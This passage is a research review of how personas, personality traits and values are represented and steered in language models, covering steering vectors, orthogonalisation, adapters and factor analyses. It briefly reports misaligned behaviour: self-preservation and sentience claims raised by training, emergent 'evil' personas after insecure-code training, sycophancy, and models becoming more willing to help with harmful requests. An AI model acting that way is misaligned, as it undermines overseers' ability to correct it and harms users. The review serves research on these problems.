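In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) applied dictionaries of about 65,000 features to a small model, Gemma 3 4B. The model responded to emotional messages as the default assistant and as four characters: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. It also wrote stories. The averages for these six settings could span at most five directions, yet at the middle layer, 225 features passed the researchers' tests for being consistently active and distinguishing between the settings. Of these, 48 affected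 the tone of the writing, such as by making it gritty or childlike, and 24 introduced a subject such as teaching or machinery. Almost all the tone features also changed the default assistant's style when the researchers steered with them.

The 225 features can't be read as a count of personality dimensions, because a larger dictionary can split one feature into several, looser tests would have selected more, and many of the features concern dogs or factories rather than character. Still, the result shows that a count based on averaged vectors can miss most of the detail that distinguishes a model's characters. The assistant and the four characters shared 24 of the selected features at an early layer but only nine at a late one, so an analysis of one middle layer may also miss later distinctions.

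*Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) applies the same idea to traits. It ranks the features that promote or suppress each trait in an eight-billion-parameter model, and so treats a trait as a collection of features instead of a single direction.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that none of their models was a frontier model. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, tested a larger model, Qwen3-235B. They gave it 1,000 short descriptions of people, recorded the activation at the end of each prompt, and calculated the participation ratio at each of the 94 layers to see how training changes it. Training the model on insecure computer code, which makes models behave badly in unrelated ways, lowered the ratio at the final layer by 10.5%. Training on secure code lowered it about a third as much. Across all layers, however, the two kinds of training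 differed by only about half a percentage point on average, and the study ran each kind only once.

The number of dimensions can therefore change while a model's size and architecture stay the same. It can also fall while the characters become more different from one another. In all four models that Costa and Vicente trained on insecure code, including this one, the characters' average answers to a moral questionnaire differed at least 37% more after the training than before, because the models chose the ends of the scale more often.

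### Dimensions, regions and minds

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) use the work on persona space to consider what should count as one mind, if language models have anything like minds. Earlier candidates included the whole model and the model as it runs in a single conversation. Beckmann and Butlin add two based on personas, which they define more narrowly than most researchers do, as stable profiles of values and dispositions that can recur. A mind might be the part of a conversation in which one persona is active, or the machinery in a model that produces a given persona wherever that persona appears.

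These views are attractive because a persona has fairly consistent values, while a model, and even a single conversation, can switch between characters. The main worry is that a model can play any number of characters, which would make minds far too easy to create. Beckmann and Butlin think a low-dimensional persona space eases this worry, because the apparently endless characters would then vary along only a handful of dimensions. They call the evidence "promising but still limited", since it comes from one study of fairly small open models. The study by Geng and colleagues adds some support, but it used an even smaller model.

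Having few dimensions would not be enough to separate one mind from the next, though, because characters can vary smoothly across a plane with no natural boundary between them. The second of the two views, at least, also requires separate regions that a model tends to settle into and is hard to push out of. PCA eigenvalues can't reveal these regions, because they can be the same for an even cloud of points and a few tight clumps.

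Beckmann and Butlin look for such regions in models trained on harmful data. Models trained on different kinds, such as bad medical advice and dangerous sports tips, end up with similar "evil" personas, which suggests that the region existed before that training. They regard a role like Charles Darwin as a shallow performance on top of the assistant. The sparse autoencoder results fit this view, because a feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of the responses from every character, including the dog. If most of the 275 roles are performances of this kind, then the components that Lu and colleagues found describe the range of roles the assistant can play, and are weaker evidence of how many deeper profiles a model contains.

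Beckmann and Butlin ran two small experiments to test what the Assistant Axis does during a conversation. In the first, Qwen 3 32B had gradually come to present itself as a conscious being. The researchers shifted only the stored activations from its earlier replies, by about 15% along the axis, and asked ten times who it was. The model called itself a language model every time after this change, and a "ghost in the machine" every time without it.

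In the second experiment, Beckmann and Butlin held the model near the assistant end of the axis while it wrote its replies, and compared this with an unrestricted run of the same conversation. The replies differed along the axis, as expected, but while the model was reading the user's messages, its position on the axis was nearly the same in both runs. They suggest that the model uses the axis to represent the user while reading. If they are right, at least one component of persona space describes the user as well as the character the model is playing.

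## Can traits from one or several frameworks be steered independently?

If each trait has its own direction in a model, researchers should be able to steer one trait without moving the others. Findings from studies of the steering vectors themselves seem to conflict on whether this is so.

*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, compared three sets of traits in three model families. The Big Five and Myers-Briggs vectors were nearly perpendicular, with effective ranks of 97–99% of the maximum. An ad hoc collection of traits reached only 85%. The paper concludes that independence depends mainly on the framework's design and much less on the model.

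Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, concluded that the Big Five share a low-dimensional subspace. They calculated a vector for each trait from texts labelled high or low on it. In each of four models, three principal components explained 93–96% of the variance among the five vectors. In their published table, the vectors for extraversion and openness had a cosine of 0.68.

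### One table, several answers

Much of the apparent contradiction between the two papers arises because they describe their vectors with different measures. The cosines Bhandari and colleagues published are enough to calculate all the measures for a single set of vectors.

| | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.334 | | | |
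| Extraversion | 0.246 | 0.036 | | |
| Neuroticism | −0.554 | −0.411 | −0.456 | |
| Openness | 0.373 | 0.334 | 0.682 | −0.479 |

With 1s on the diagonal, the full table has eigenvalues of about 2.60, 1.07, 0.67, 0.43 and 0.23. If the five vectors were perpendicular, each eigenvalue would be 1.

| Measure | These vectors | Five perpendicular vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the largest direction | 52% | 20% |
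| Share of the three largest | 87% | 60% |
| Share of the three largest, after subtracting the average vector | 93% | 75% |
| Participation ratio | 2.9 | 5 |
| Effective rank, from eigenvalues | 3.6 (73% of the maximum) | 5 |
| Effective rank, from their square roots | 4.6 (92% of the maximum) | 5 |

A paper could call these vectors nearly independent because their effective rank is 92%, or low-dimensional because three components explain 93% of the variance. The 93% is weaker evidence of low dimensionality than it seems, because three components would explain 75% of the variance even for five perpendicular vectors.

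Effective rank can also stay high when vectors overlap, especially under the usual definition, which uses the square roots of the eigenvalues. Under that definition, five vectors score 99% if every pair has a cosine of 0.16, and 97% if every pair has a cosine of 0.29. The typical (root-mean-square) cosine in the table is 0.42. If the workshop paper used the usual definition, its Big Five vectors overlapped less than those in the table, but they may still have been some way from perpendicular.

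Naming a trait by its opposite pole can change the PCA result. Calling neuroticism "emotional stability" reverses one vector without adding information, but it changes the average that PCA subtracts, so the first component's share of the variance falls from 50% to about 44%. The measures that don't subtract the average stay the same.

With neuroticism reversed, all ten pairwise cosines between the five trait vectors are positive, and the sum of the vectors accounts for almost exactly the same 52% as the largest direction. The largest direction therefore runs from the undesirable end of every trait to the desirable end, like the evaluative factor in questionnaires.

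The model's strongest link, between extraversion and openness, is harder to justify from human data, because the two traits correlated at less than 0.2 in the questionnaires that Schimmack examined.

### Overlap between frameworks

Neither paper's result shows whether different frameworks overlap. A model could use the same perpendicular vectors for the Myers-Briggs scales and their Big Five counterparts, and each framework would still have an effective rank of 100%.

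No published study appears to report cosine similarities between trait vectors from two personality frameworks. The workshop paper extracted vectors for the Big Five and the Myers-Briggs, but it reports only on whether traits are independent within each framework. Overlap between frameworks, the first of the three meanings of "collapse", is therefore essentially untested in activations.

Other studies have each examined a single framework. *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B with sparse autoencoder features for the Dark Triad. *Steering Geometry* (2026) extracted vectors for a 20-value version of Schwartz's theory and found high cosine similarities between compatible values and low or negative ones between conflicting values. In Schwartz's theory, values depend on one another, so perpendicular vectors would have been a bad sign. A framework's design can therefore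 either prevent overlap between vectors or make it correct.

Two studies cover both a recognised personality framework and traits outside it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) built vectors for 53 traits, including the Big Five, "evil" and "sycophantic". *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2025) compared the six HEXACO traits with sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy. It used models of up to three billion parameters and 200 pairs of contrasting texts for each vector.

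In preliminary results from Jain and colleagues, sycophancy was closest to extraversion and had little or no relation to openness, conscientiousness or emotionality. It was also noticeably similar to honesty-humility. That is odd, because it is people low in honesty-humility who flatter others to get what they want. The researchers suggest that modesty, one part of the trait, makes a model more deferential. The vectors may also reflect some unrelated feature of the texts, so the researchers plan to make the texts more varied.

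### Spillover onto other traits

In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) tested whether the geometry of trait vectors predicts the effects of steering in Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B. They steered each model up and then down on one trait at a time while it answered interview versions of Big Five questions. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 to 5 on all five traits. A vector's effect on a trait is the difference between the "up" and "down" scores, so it can't exceed 4.

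They also tried several ways of removing the overlap between vectors. The most even-handed is symmetric orthogonalisation, which finds the perpendicular set closest to the original one:

D′ = G^(−1/2) D

Here the rows of D are the five vectors, scaled to length 1, and G is their table of cosines. These are the effects of the perpendicular vectors in Llama:

| Steered trait | Effect on extraversion | On openness | On agreeableness | On conscientiousness | On neuroticism |
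|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 1.88 | 1.25 | −0.38 | −2.50 |
| Openness | 3.00 | 2.90 | 2.70 | 1.90 | −3.00 |
| Agreeableness | 2.44 | 2.89 | 3.67 | 2.78 | −3.11 |
| Conscientiousness | −1.11 | 1.44 | 2.56 | 2.89 | −2.00 |
| Neuroticism | −1.63 | −1.38 | −3.13 | −2.50 | 3.25 |

Steering openness changed extraversion and neuroticism slightly more than it changed openness. Across the table, the average effect on the intended trait was 3.14, and the average size of the effect on the others was 2.18, or 69% as much. Orthogonalisation hardly reduced the unintended effects. The largest one for each vector fell from an average of 3.08 to 2.86 in Llama and from 2.62 to 2.24 in Ministral.

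In 18 of the 20 cases, making one trait more desirable had the unintended effect of making the other more desirable too. Both exceptions involve conscientiousness and extraversion, the pair with the lowest cosine in the 2025 table. The authors describe the changes as movement along "a broader social axis", and the evaluative factor seems a good candidate for that axis.

Some spillover would be realistic, because the Big Five also correlate in people. But by Schimmack's figures, someone one standard deviation above average in openness should be less than 0.2 standard deviations above average in extraversion. In Llama, steering moved the two traits about equally. Points on a judge's scale aren't standard deviations, and very strong steering can exaggerate spillover, since the intended trait reaches the end of the scale while the others keep moving. Neither caveat seems big enough to explain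 the difference.

### Why making vectors perpendicular changes so little

Orthogonalisation leaves the vectors mostly intact. In Llama, the cosine between each new vector and its original was between 0.83 and 0.94, so the vectors rotated by about 20 to 34 degrees.

Perpendicular steering vectors can also share a component. For example, north-east and south-east are perpendicular, but both point partly east. If east represents social desirability, steering along either vector will make the model more likeable.

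Based on the 2025 cosines, the vectors have an average absolute cosine of about 0.72 with the largest shared direction before orthogonalisation. Symmetric orthogonalisation divides each cosine by the square root of the largest eigenvalue (√2.60, or 1.61), which reduces the average to about 0.45. The vectors no longer overlap with one another, but they keep about 60% of their original push towards the desirable or undesirable end.

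A second method, Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, gives this explanation some support. It takes the traits in order and removes from each vector whatever it shares with the earlier ones, so later vectors lose more of the common direction. With it, steering agreeableness in Llama changed conscientiousness and extraversion by 0.67 each, compared with 2.78 and 2.44 in the table above. But spillover from neuroticism remained large, and there was no comparable drop for agreeableness in Ministral. Two of Llama's five vectors also steered backwards, perhaps because standard software can return such vectors with either sign.

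The workshop paper also applied Gram–Schmidt, which had a negligible effect on behaviour. The paper calls this surprising, but it is to be expected for the Big Five and Myers-Briggs, because their vectors are already nearly perpendicular and the procedure barely changes them.

Removing the overlap also has drawbacks. In the 2025 paper, Bhandari and colleagues found that strict orthogonality made steering much weaker, so they applied it only to pairs with cosines above 0.5. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, steering kept its strength but the text became less fluent. For openness, fluency scores fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when steering up and from 3.8 to about 2.8 when steering down. The two papers differ in what got worse, but in both, the shared part of the vectors seems to help the model write naturally in character.

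### Detecting a trait and producing it

The method used to find a direction can also determine whether traits look separate. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and explain its answers. It then gave the model these explanations as character descriptions, recorded its activations on unrelated questions, and used linear regression to find the direction that best predicted each trait score.

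The five directions were nearly perpendicular. They also separated adjectives at opposite ends of each trait, even though the regression had not used those adjectives, so the directions contain information about personality.

They are weaker evidence that the model itself keeps the traits separate. Each trait was measured with ten items that had five possible answers each, so only 41 scores were possible. The researchers averaged the activations of all characters with the same score. They then fitted a direction with 8,192 coordinates to at most 41 averages per trait, and many other directions would fit those averages equally well.

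Noise also makes vectors look more independent than they are, because random directions in so many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. If half of each vector's squared length were noise, a true cosine of 0.68 would appear as 0.34. This applies to every finding of near-perpendicular vectors, including the workshop paper's.

In the same study, the directions of greatest variance for different traits tended to line up with one another, which suggests a shared direction. They were also almost perpendicular to some of the regression directions. A model could therefore have one large direction that many traits share and several smaller ones that distinguish them. Regression could find the smaller directions, but a difference between average activations would mostly capture the large one.

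Those smaller directions gave only limited control. In one test, the model was given ten statements about extraversion and chose five that described it. Steering shifted its choices from introverted to extraverted statements. Steering had no effect when the prompt also described an extraverted character, and the researchers saw little change in open-ended answers. All ten statements were about extraversion, so the test can't show whether steering also changed other traits.

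Other comparisons also suggest that a direction can be good for detecting a trait but bad for producing it. In *Not Neurotic Enough!*, Sheta found that only activation addition reliably raised and lowered all five traits in small Llama models. *The Steerable Self* found that activation addition raised the judge's scores by about 25% at the best layer, while steering with probes (directions trained to detect a trait) was unreliable.

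### Combining traits

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, make the most optimistic case for independent control. They gave each end of each Big Five trait its own vector, so "outgoing" and "solitary" have separate vectors. They describe the ten vectors as approximately orthogonal, although vectors for opposite ends of a trait had strongly negative cosine similarities, and the "nervous" vector resembled the "careless" one. Adding the "outgoing" and "compassionate" vectors made Qwen 2.5 7B score high on both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting "compassionate" from "outgoing" kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness.

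They also tested one pair more carefully, varying the strength of the compassionate vector from −1 to 2 while holding the outgoing vector fixed. Each step changed agreeableness by an average of 5.3 points out of 100 and extraversion by 0.6, so the unintended effect was 11% of the intended one. With the perpendicular vectors in Llama, the figure for the same pair was 66%.

The test measured spillover only from compassion to extraversion. Another experiment in the paper gives some information about the reverse. At a strength of −1, the compassionate vector on its own lowered the compassion score by 19 points, from 90.8 to 71.8. With the outgoing vector also active, the same change lowered agreeableness by less than 6 points, from 91.0 to 85.3. If the judge used the same scale in both experiments, as it appears to have, the outgoing vector cancelled most of the effect of subtracting compassion,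 so the two vectors' effects were not additive.

Feng and colleagues did not run the controlled test on any pair that includes neuroticism, or on extraversion and openness, where the cosines in the 2025 table are largest. Their results show that independent control is sometimes possible, but one favourable pair isn't enough to establish it for the whole framework.

In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted a separate vector for each combination of traits. Carl Jung's theory, on which the Myers-Briggs draws, describes thinking, feeling, sensing and intuition, each in an introverted and an extraverted form. Zai and colleagues collected over 2,100 fictional characters with scores on all eight functions. To find the vector for a single function, they subtracted the average activation for the ten lowest-scoring characters from the average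 for the ten highest. For a combination, such as introverted thinking with extraverted intuition, they ranked the characters by the sum of the two scores and extracted the vector in the same way.

They then looked for the weights that would best rebuild each joint vector from the two single ones:

joint vector ≈ w₁ × first vector + w₂ × second vector

The length of what remains is the residual. Because the joint vectors have length 1, the squared residual is the share that the single vectors fail to explain. Averaged over twelve joint targets, the shares they do explain are:

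| Model | Two matching functions | Two unrelated functions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 38% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 87% | 38% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 93% | 82% |

Most of each joint vector is therefore a weighted sum of its parts. But unrelated functions also explain much of each joint vector, which again suggests that the vectors share a direction. Gemma's 93% is weak evidence about matching functions in particular, since almost any two functions would explain nearly as much.

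Zai and colleagues interpret the remainder as part of the joint target that single vectors miss. That may be right, but with only ten characters in each group, some of it could come from the choice of characters. Repeating the extraction with ten different characters would show how much. The 84% might also be too high because the joint and single vectors share some of the same data, since a character who ranks at the top for each function will usually rank at the top for their sum. Zai and colleagues did not test whether the rebuilt vectors steer as well as the originals.

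Some of the eight functions also remained more distinct than others. In a two-dimensional PCA plot of each model's vectors, the two kinds of thinking lay close together, as did the two kinds of feeling, while introverted and extraverted intuition pointed away from each other. Zai and colleagues note that this matches Jung's distinction between judging and perceiving functions. They warn that Jung's theory lacks the validation of the Big Five, so there is no good human baseline for deciding which functions a model should separate.

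### The same trait in different characters

Most researchers extract trait vectors from a model's default assistant persona. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* also extracted them while the model played other personas. The vector for the same trait, such as assertiveness, differed between personas, and the differences were consistent across traits and personas. These differences corresponded to differences in how well the vectors steered the model and detected the trait.

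The cosines between trait vectors may therefore reflect only how one character expresses those traits. Extraversion and openness could overlap heavily in the default assistant, whose outgoing answers also tend to sound curious, but much less in an outgoing character who hates anything new. Vectors from the assistant could therefore misrepresent how traits relate in simulations of people, which use many personas.

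This finding might also help explain why steering failed when the prompt described a character. The regression directions were averages over hundreds of characters, and the average direction for extraversion may not be right for any particular character.

### The model, the training pairs or the judge?

Spillover could come from the judge's associations between traits. In the 2025 paper, Bhandari and colleagues told the judge to look for "positive affect" when scoring extraversion and "negative affect" when scoring neuroticism. A cheerful answer would tend to raise the extraversion score and lower the neuroticism score, even if the two traits were completely separate in the model.

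GPT-4.1-mini could still let a good impression on one trait affect its ratings of others, even though its scores agree with people's. Feng and colleagues had three experts rate 200 responses, and the model's scores correlated with theirs at 0.91 on average. But for each response, the researchers compared scores only for the trait they were steering. Human raters also make this mistake, so a judge could agree with them closely while making it too.

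The judge can't be the whole explanation, because the two models in the 2026 study had the same judge and training pairs but responded differently to steering. With perpendicular vectors, steering extraversion up changed conscientiousness by −0.38 in Llama and +2.13 in Ministral. The neuroticism vector changed neuroticism by 3.25 in Llama and had almost no effect on it in Ministral.

Some of the spillover is also visible in the text. In the 2025 paper, Llama, when steered towards low conscientiousness, answered a question about writing an essay by proposing to copy from the internet, then added, "I'll probably fail! Everyone fails at these things!" A careful human judge would also call that answer anxious.

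The training pairs could be responsible for that, if the low-conscientiousness texts also sound more anxious or hostile than the high-conscientiousness ones. The similarity between models is consistent with this explanation. The 2025 paper tested four models from three companies, and in each, the first component explained 50–56% of the variance, the second 26–29% and the third 13–17%. The workshop paper also found that the choice of traits mattered more than the choice of model. But the models could also be similar because they learned the same associations between traits from similar web text.

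Researchers could separate these explanations by writing pairs that differ in one trait but match in tone, such as a cheerful slob and a cheerful perfectionist, and extracting new vectors from the same model. If spillover fell sharply with the same judge and steering strength, the original pairs would be the main cause; otherwise, the model itself would be the more likely source.

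## Do models vary along dimensions that human frameworks leave out?

Researchers who score a model only on the Big Five can't find dimensions outside it. Several teams have therefore built new measures from what models write and do, and have found between three and six factors. Some of these factors, such as how much a model hedges, don't clearly fit any Big Five trait.

### Adapters for the Big Five

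Baines and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Cartography*, started from the human framework before trying to do without it. They trained ten adapters, one to raise and one to lower each Big Five trait. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that researchers train while leaving the model's original weights unchanged. For each weight matrix W, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂ + …

where ΔWᵢ is the change that adapter i has learned and sᵢ is a strength that the researchers choose. A negative strength reverses an adapter, and adding several terms combines them.

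Each adapter began as a short description of a character, for example one high in extraversion and unremarkable on the other four traits. A second model wrote pairs of responses, one in character and one out of character, and the researchers trained the first model to prefer the in-character response. They then trained it on its own reflections and conversations in that character.

Each of the ten adapters changed its target trait more than any other, but also affected at least one other trait. When the researchers combined an adapter that lowers conscientiousness with one that raises extraversion in Llama 3.1 8B, both traits ended up close to the levels each adapter had produced alone. The effects on the other three traits were harder to predict.

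Some of the side effects came from the training. Traits were less entangled when the second model wrote both responses in each pair than when Llama wrote the out-of-character one. The researchers also trained a control adapter on a character with no unusual traits. This adapter changed how often Llama apologised after a user wrongly corrected it by almost as much as the high-agreeableness adapter did.

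In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) studied 24 traits, including several that human questionnaires omit, such as claiming to be sentient. They raised one trait at a time in three models, using instructions, examples or further training, and scored the responses on all 24. In the typical run, the other traits changed by an average of 27% as much as the intended one. The researchers had removed questions that brought in unintended traits, which probably helped keep this figure low.

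Much of the spillover from training on examples had little to do with the trait the examples were meant to raise. In Qwen3.5-9B, the average side effects correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the model and its base version. Almost any further training seems to undo some of the assistant's character. Two traits can therefore move together because both depend on how closely the model resembles its default assistant. Lu and colleagues found that the leading component of role vectors also measured this resemblance.

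Human trait correlations only weakly predicted how training a model on one trait affected its other traits. Hunter and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 estimate how the traits correlate in people, and these estimates correlated at 0.32 with the spillover from training on examples. Spillover in the other models was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.71. Errors in Claude's estimates could explain part of the gap, but some results were the opposite of what human data would suggest. For instance, training models to be cooperative made them less agreeable and more willing to help with harmful requests.

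### Four factors from 2,500 conversations

In the second part of *Persona Cartography*, Baines and colleagues looked for traits they had not defined in advance. Llama 3.1 8B held 2,500 conversations of 15 turns each with a simulated user, who had one of 25 personalities and followed one of 100 scenarios. After each conversation, Llama answered 72 two-option questions. Factor analysis of the answers produced four factors, which the researchers named Tone, Initiative, Didacticism and Epistemic Caution.

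Cronbach's alpha was between 0.72 and 0.87 for the four factors, which is respectable but less impressive than it looks. For k items with an average correlation of r̄,

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

so a long scale can have a high alpha even if its items are only loosely related. If each factor had 18 of the 72 questions, these alphas would require average correlations of only 0.13 to 0.27. The factors also replicated only partially in other models, and when Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questionnaire.

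All 2,500 conversations came from one model, Llama, so the factors describe how its answers change between conversations. They don't show how models, or the characters they play, differ from each other. A model with a fixed character might still be brisk with an impatient user and gentle with a distressed one, and its Tone score would change. Some of the four factors could therefore reflect the simulated users as much as Llama.

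Baines and colleagues then trained one adapter to raise Initiative, the factor that explained the most variance, and another to lower it. The first raised it as intended, but the second had a weaker and less specific effect. Both lowered Epistemic Caution. If initiative and caution were linked in the model, the two adapters should have moved caution in opposite directions, so the shared drop looks more like another side effect of the training procedure. The researchers measured success with scores on the same factors, so it is unclear how much the model's behaviour changed outside the questionnaire.

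### A value system from models' own text

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, applied the lexical hypothesis to values, using models' writing in place of a dictionary. Their method has five steps:

1. A model extracts "perceptions", or short statements that express a value, from responses that language models have written. One example is "Belief in following one's heart and pursuing joyful projects".
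2. A second model names the values behind each perception. Together with words from an earlier study, this gave 1,183 different values.
3. The researchers remove near-duplicates and keep the more common word each time, which left 123 values.
4. Each of 693 subjects (33 models, each with 21 different prompts) answers 123 requests for advice, and a third model scores the answers on every value.
5. PCA reduces the scores to a few factors.

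Ye and colleagues also scored the same subjects on Schwartz's ten values. The last column shows the Schwartz value that correlates most strongly with each factor.

| Factor | Typical values | Cronbach's alpha | Closest Schwartz value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Responsibility | Equity, empathy, teamwork | 0.96 | Benevolence (0.65) |
| Risk-Taking | Challenge, boldness, adventure | 0.92 | Security (−0.78) |
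| Rule-Following | Realism, order, responsibility | 0.84 | Security (0.62) |
| Self-Competence | Confidence, impact, proactivity | 0.76 | Achievement (0.66) |
| Rationality | Objectivity, evidence, logic | 0.72 | Universalism (0.47) |

Four of the five factors look like rearrangements of Schwartz's values. Risk-Taking, for example, correlates at −0.72 with conformity and at 0.60 with self-direction, so it follows one of the main conflicts in his circular model of values. This is partly by design, because 19 of the 21 prompts told the model to hold a value from a detailed version of Schwartz's theory. Similarly, the stories used by Suh and colleagues already contained the five traits they recovered.

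Rationality is the best candidate for a dimension that human frameworks leave out. Ye and colleagues point out that it correlates below 0.5 with all of Schwartz's values, and they connect this to models being more rational than people. The 0.5 cut-off is a weak argument, since correcting for unreliability in the Rationality scores alone would raise the largest correlation from 0.47 to 0.55. The explanation that models are more rational than people is also doubtful, because a factor reflects differences among the models tested. If they were all equally rational, there would be no Rationality factor, even if they were far more rational than people.

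The subjects differed in how much they valued logic and evidence, even though none of the 21 prompts mentioned either. This is a better reason to think that Schwartz's values miss a real difference among models. The difference may not be unique to models, since psychologists have separate questionnaires for how much people rely on reasoning and evidence.

The evidence that the new system beats Schwartz's is mixed. In a test of how well each system explained the correlations between values, the five factors scored 0.68 on a measure of fit for which 0.90 is a common minimum. Schwartz's four larger groups scored 0.56 and his ten values 0.23. On a second measure, the five factors did slightly worse than either of Schwartz's groupings. The comparison also gave the new system an advantage, because Ye and colleagues had dropped values that didn't fit their factors clearly, and the published factors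 contain only 92 of the 123 values.

### What agents do

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, used public records of agents rather than questionnaires or special prompts. Agents are models that carry out tasks by running commands and using other tools. The final sample had 27,803 records from 80 models. One set of 211 features described the sequence of actions, such as how often planning followed an evaluation. Another set of 107 came from a program that counts kinds of words.

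The researchers adjusted each feature for the effects of the task and the software around the model. They then kept only the features that were stable within a task, ranked models similarly across tasks and distinguished one model from another, which left 79 of the 318. Separate factor analyses of the action and language features found two factors for actions (Planful and Deliberate) and four for language (Talkative, Responsible, Energetic and Absolutist).

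The models' Big Five questionnaire scores were almost unrelated to these factors, with an average absolute correlation of 0.11. Even Energetic and extraversion correlated at only 0.07. The models' self-reports may be inaccurate, so these results don't establish that the Big Five miss the ways in which agents differ. Contreras found an average correlation of only 0.09 between what models reported and how people rated their behaviour, even though that questionnaire was about things models typically do. A fairer test would have judges rate the agents' records on the Big Five and compare those ratings with the six factors.

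The factors' names also suggest broader traits than their features measure. The "Responsible" factor mostly measures the use of words like "we", "please" and "thanks". Its correlation with a model's release date is −0.68, so newer models tend to score lower. Zhao and colleagues suspect that training for agent work has made models terser, which seems a more likely explanation than a decline in responsibility.

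### Why the count stays small

These attempts to escape human scales have mostly ended with about as many factors as the human scales have.

| Study | What differs between rows | Measures | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Persona Cartography* | 2,500 conversations with one model | 72 questions | 4 |
| Ye and colleagues | 693 pairings of a model and a prompt | 123 values | 5 |
| Contreras | 25 models | 240 questions | 5 |
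| Hunter and colleagues | 73 to 89 altered versions of each model | 19 traits | 3 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 80 models | 79 features | 6 |

One explanation is that models really do vary in only a few broad ways. Another is that the measures could not have shown many more. In a simple factor model, the answers to a questionnaire are

y = Af + e

where f lists the model's positions on its underlying dimensions, A records how strongly each item reflects each dimension, and e is whatever is unique to each item, including error. If no item reflects a dimension, its column in A contains only zeros, and no amount of data will reveal it. If only one item does, factor analysis can't distinguish the dimension from that item's own noise, because a factor is by definition something that several measures share.

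Suppose a 72-item questionnaire has fifteen items for each of four dimensions and twelve items that are each unrelated to every other item. If the items within each group of fifteen correlate at 0.3, each group produces an eigenvalue of 1 + 14 × 0.3, or 5.2, while the twelve unrelated items have eigenvalues of 1. Most researchers would report four factors, although the answers vary in sixteen independent ways. Replacing the twelve unrelated items with twelve about one new quality would produce a fifth factor without any change to the language model.

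Self-preservation was a similar case in the study by Hunter and colleagues. Harmless-looking training raised it more often than it raised any other worrying trait, and training models to claim sentience raised it the most. But none of the other 18 traits in the factor analysis measured quite the same thing, and self-preservation's average loading on every factor was close to zero. Hunter and colleagues also left out five of their original 24 traits, including certainty and strict adherence to procedure, because these were not personality traits in the human sense. Traits like these might have formed a factor of their own.

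Psychologists face the same problem when they study people. Peabody and Goldberg (1989), in *Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors*, treated the choice of variables as one of three influences on which factors appear. When they chose 57 scales to represent common trait terms, they found versions of the Big Five in all seven of their data sets. Saucier (2000), in *Isms and the Structure of Social Attitudes*, wrote items from the definitions of 266 words ending in "-ism" and found three or four factors of social attitudes instead.

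*High dimensionality structure in English language personality type nouns* reanalysed ratings of people on 372 nouns for types of person. A 13-factor solution was robust across different methods, and nearly half of its factors had no close counterpart among the Big Five. A one-factor solution was even more robust but much less informative, and a 32-factor solution was also fairly robust. The choice among them depends on how much detail a researcher wants.

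The choice of how many factors to keep matters for models too. Contreras used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor if its eigenvalue is larger than random data would produce. This suggested 19 factors, but he thought most of them were small artefacts of the method, so he compared solutions with five to nine factors and chose five. He may be right about the artefacts, but the excellent replication of the five factors doesn't show that there are no others. Ye and colleagues' eigenvalues levelled off at the fifth or sixth component, so their decision was closer. They kept five because those were reliable.

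### How new are the new dimensions?

Some themes recur. Initiative resembles Planful, and Epistemic Caution resembles the factor Contreras calls Guardedness. Didacticism may be related to his Verbosity. But these names could mislead in the same way as the names of human scales. For example, Guardedness includes refusing ambiguous requests, which a model could do without expressing any uncertainty about facts. Nobody has scored the same models on all these factors to see which match.

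Contreras concludes that his five factors are distinct from the Big Five because none of the 25 correlations between them was statistically significant. But with only 25 models and a correction for multiple tests, a correlation had to reach about 0.59 to be significant. The strongest was 0.53 (28% shared variance), so the factors may still overlap considerably with the Big Five.

The new factors may also reflect the assistant's job more than they reflect anything about models. Workers on a customer helpline probably differ in how much they hedge, explain and suggest next steps, and a Big Five questionnaire would not measure most of that either. Scoring transcripts of human helpline staff on the same measures would show whether these differences are peculiar to models.

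## Do simulated people vary in fewer ways than real people?

Simulated people's questionnaire answers usually vary in fewer ways than real people's. In the most direct comparison so far, the simulated answers had about five effective dimensions, while the human answers had nearly ten. Random error in the human answers probably accounts for part of that difference, and some studies widen such gaps by describing personas with crude labels.

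Researchers test this by having a model answer one questionnaire as many different personas, then comparing its answers with those of real people. A PCA of role vectors can't replace this test, because averaging hides how characters react to particular questions.

### Eight models and 1,144 personas

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, built 1,144 personas by randomly combining 26 attributes, including age, country, social class, hobbies and a low, neutral or high level of each Big Five trait. They removed impossible combinations, such as a five-year-old accountant. Eight models, most of them small and open, answered the 44-item Big Five Inventory as each persona. The comparison group was 2,058 Americans who had answered the same items.

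Each set of answers is a point in a 44-dimensional space. Xiao and colleagues used three measures to compare the cloud of simulated points with the cloud of human points.

Coverage is the share of real people who have a persona nearby. It draws a sphere around each person that reaches as far as their kth nearest fellow human, and counts the spheres that contain a persona:

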